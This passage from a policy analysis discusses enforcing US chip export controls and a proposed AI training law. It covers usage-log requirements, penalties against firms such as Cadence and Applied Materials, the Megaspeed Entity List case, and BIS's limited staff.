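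Location checks would have helped with the boxes in Malaysia if the chips had later been switched on in China, but they would not have revealed INF Tech's use of chips that stayed in Jakarta. Officials would also need the operator's usage logs to tell whether a cluster had performed one large training run or thousands of small jobs. A training law should therefore require operators to keep these logs for several years, because an inspector who arrives after the run will find the chips doing other work.

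Outside researchers can find some leads without inspecting sites. C4ADS (2026), a Washington organisation that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to identify three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China, including direct purchases by Chinese universities and research institutes.

### Fines and loss of access

An American parent is the easiest party to punish. In 2025 Cadence, a Californian maker of chip-design software, agreed to pay about $140 million over its Chinese subsidiary's part in sales to a military university. In February 2026 Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, agreed to pay about $252 million over shipments to China through its Korean subsidiary. The Commerce and Justice departments also report charges against 17 defendants in six semiconductor-smuggling investigations, though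 charges are only allegations until a court convicts.

Export law generally allows a civil penalty of twice the value of the transaction. For the 90-day run costing about $140 million, the penalty would be about $280 million, or 0.07% of Alphabet's annual revenue. The FRONTIER Act's penalty of up to $10 million a day for defying an emergency order would come to up to $900 million over the same 90 days. Fines on this scale might not deter the largest developers. A fine set as a percentage of turnover, as in the EU AI Act, would be simpler and would affect companies of different sizes similarly.

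A foreign operator with no American assets can ignore a fine, but it can't easily replace Nvidia as a supplier. Putting the operator on the Entity List threatens that supply, because BIS reviews licence applications for listed companies with a presumption of denial. Nvidia had already stopped selling directly to Megaspeed in June 2025, some 17 months before Megaspeed was listed. Listing is a powerful penalty for a cloud company that plans to keep growing, but a weak one for an operator that already has the 32,500 chips it needs.

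### Whether the failures come from the law or its enforcement

Critics could conclude from this record that American rules don't work abroad. After about two years, with help from Singapore and access to Nvidia's sales records, the US government has not publicly shown that Megaspeed sent a single chip to China. Epoch AI's middle estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents suggests many other shipments went undetected. The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia's gear* cites a lawyer in Southeast Asia who said workarounds were relatively easy for Chinese companies.

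Much of the record is weak evidence about enforcement, however, because BIS had told companies that it did not regulate rentals. Reporters found the INF Tech, Tencent and ByteDance deals, which involved identifiable companies, large payments and, in at least two cases, a publicly listed seller. If the law had clearly required a licence, officials with the power to demand records could probably have found them too.

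The Megaspeed timeline also suggests that the early steps can be quick. Nvidia cut off the company, and agents inspected it, within about a month of the request for records. The Entity List designation then took another 17 months. The committee that decides on listings includes the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State, according to the Federal Register, so it needs no foreign government's permission. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that the committee had added nobody since October 2025. Senator Pete Ricketts has proposed a 30-day deadline for deciding on Megaspeed, and a general deadline would be sensible in any training law.

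BIS has had few people to do this work. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that a single BIS export control officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia. BIS's budget was about $191 million in 2024, less than a tenth of what ByteDance was reportedly spending through Aolani Cloud. Congress has since increased the budget, but the November rule gives BIS many more data centres to check.

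Poor funding and slow decisions therefore explain more of the record than the limits of American power do, at least for companies that need American chips and operate in countries willing to help. More inspectors would not make an unwilling host state open its data centres, and would do little against an operator that no longer needed to buy chips.

A training rule would also have to be enforced faster than a chip control. A smuggled chip remains useful for years, so a penalty after two years can still limit the damage. A 90-day training run would have finished by then, and its developer could have copied the model anywhere. Officials could still fine the company afterwards, but to stop the run they would need to know about it before it started.
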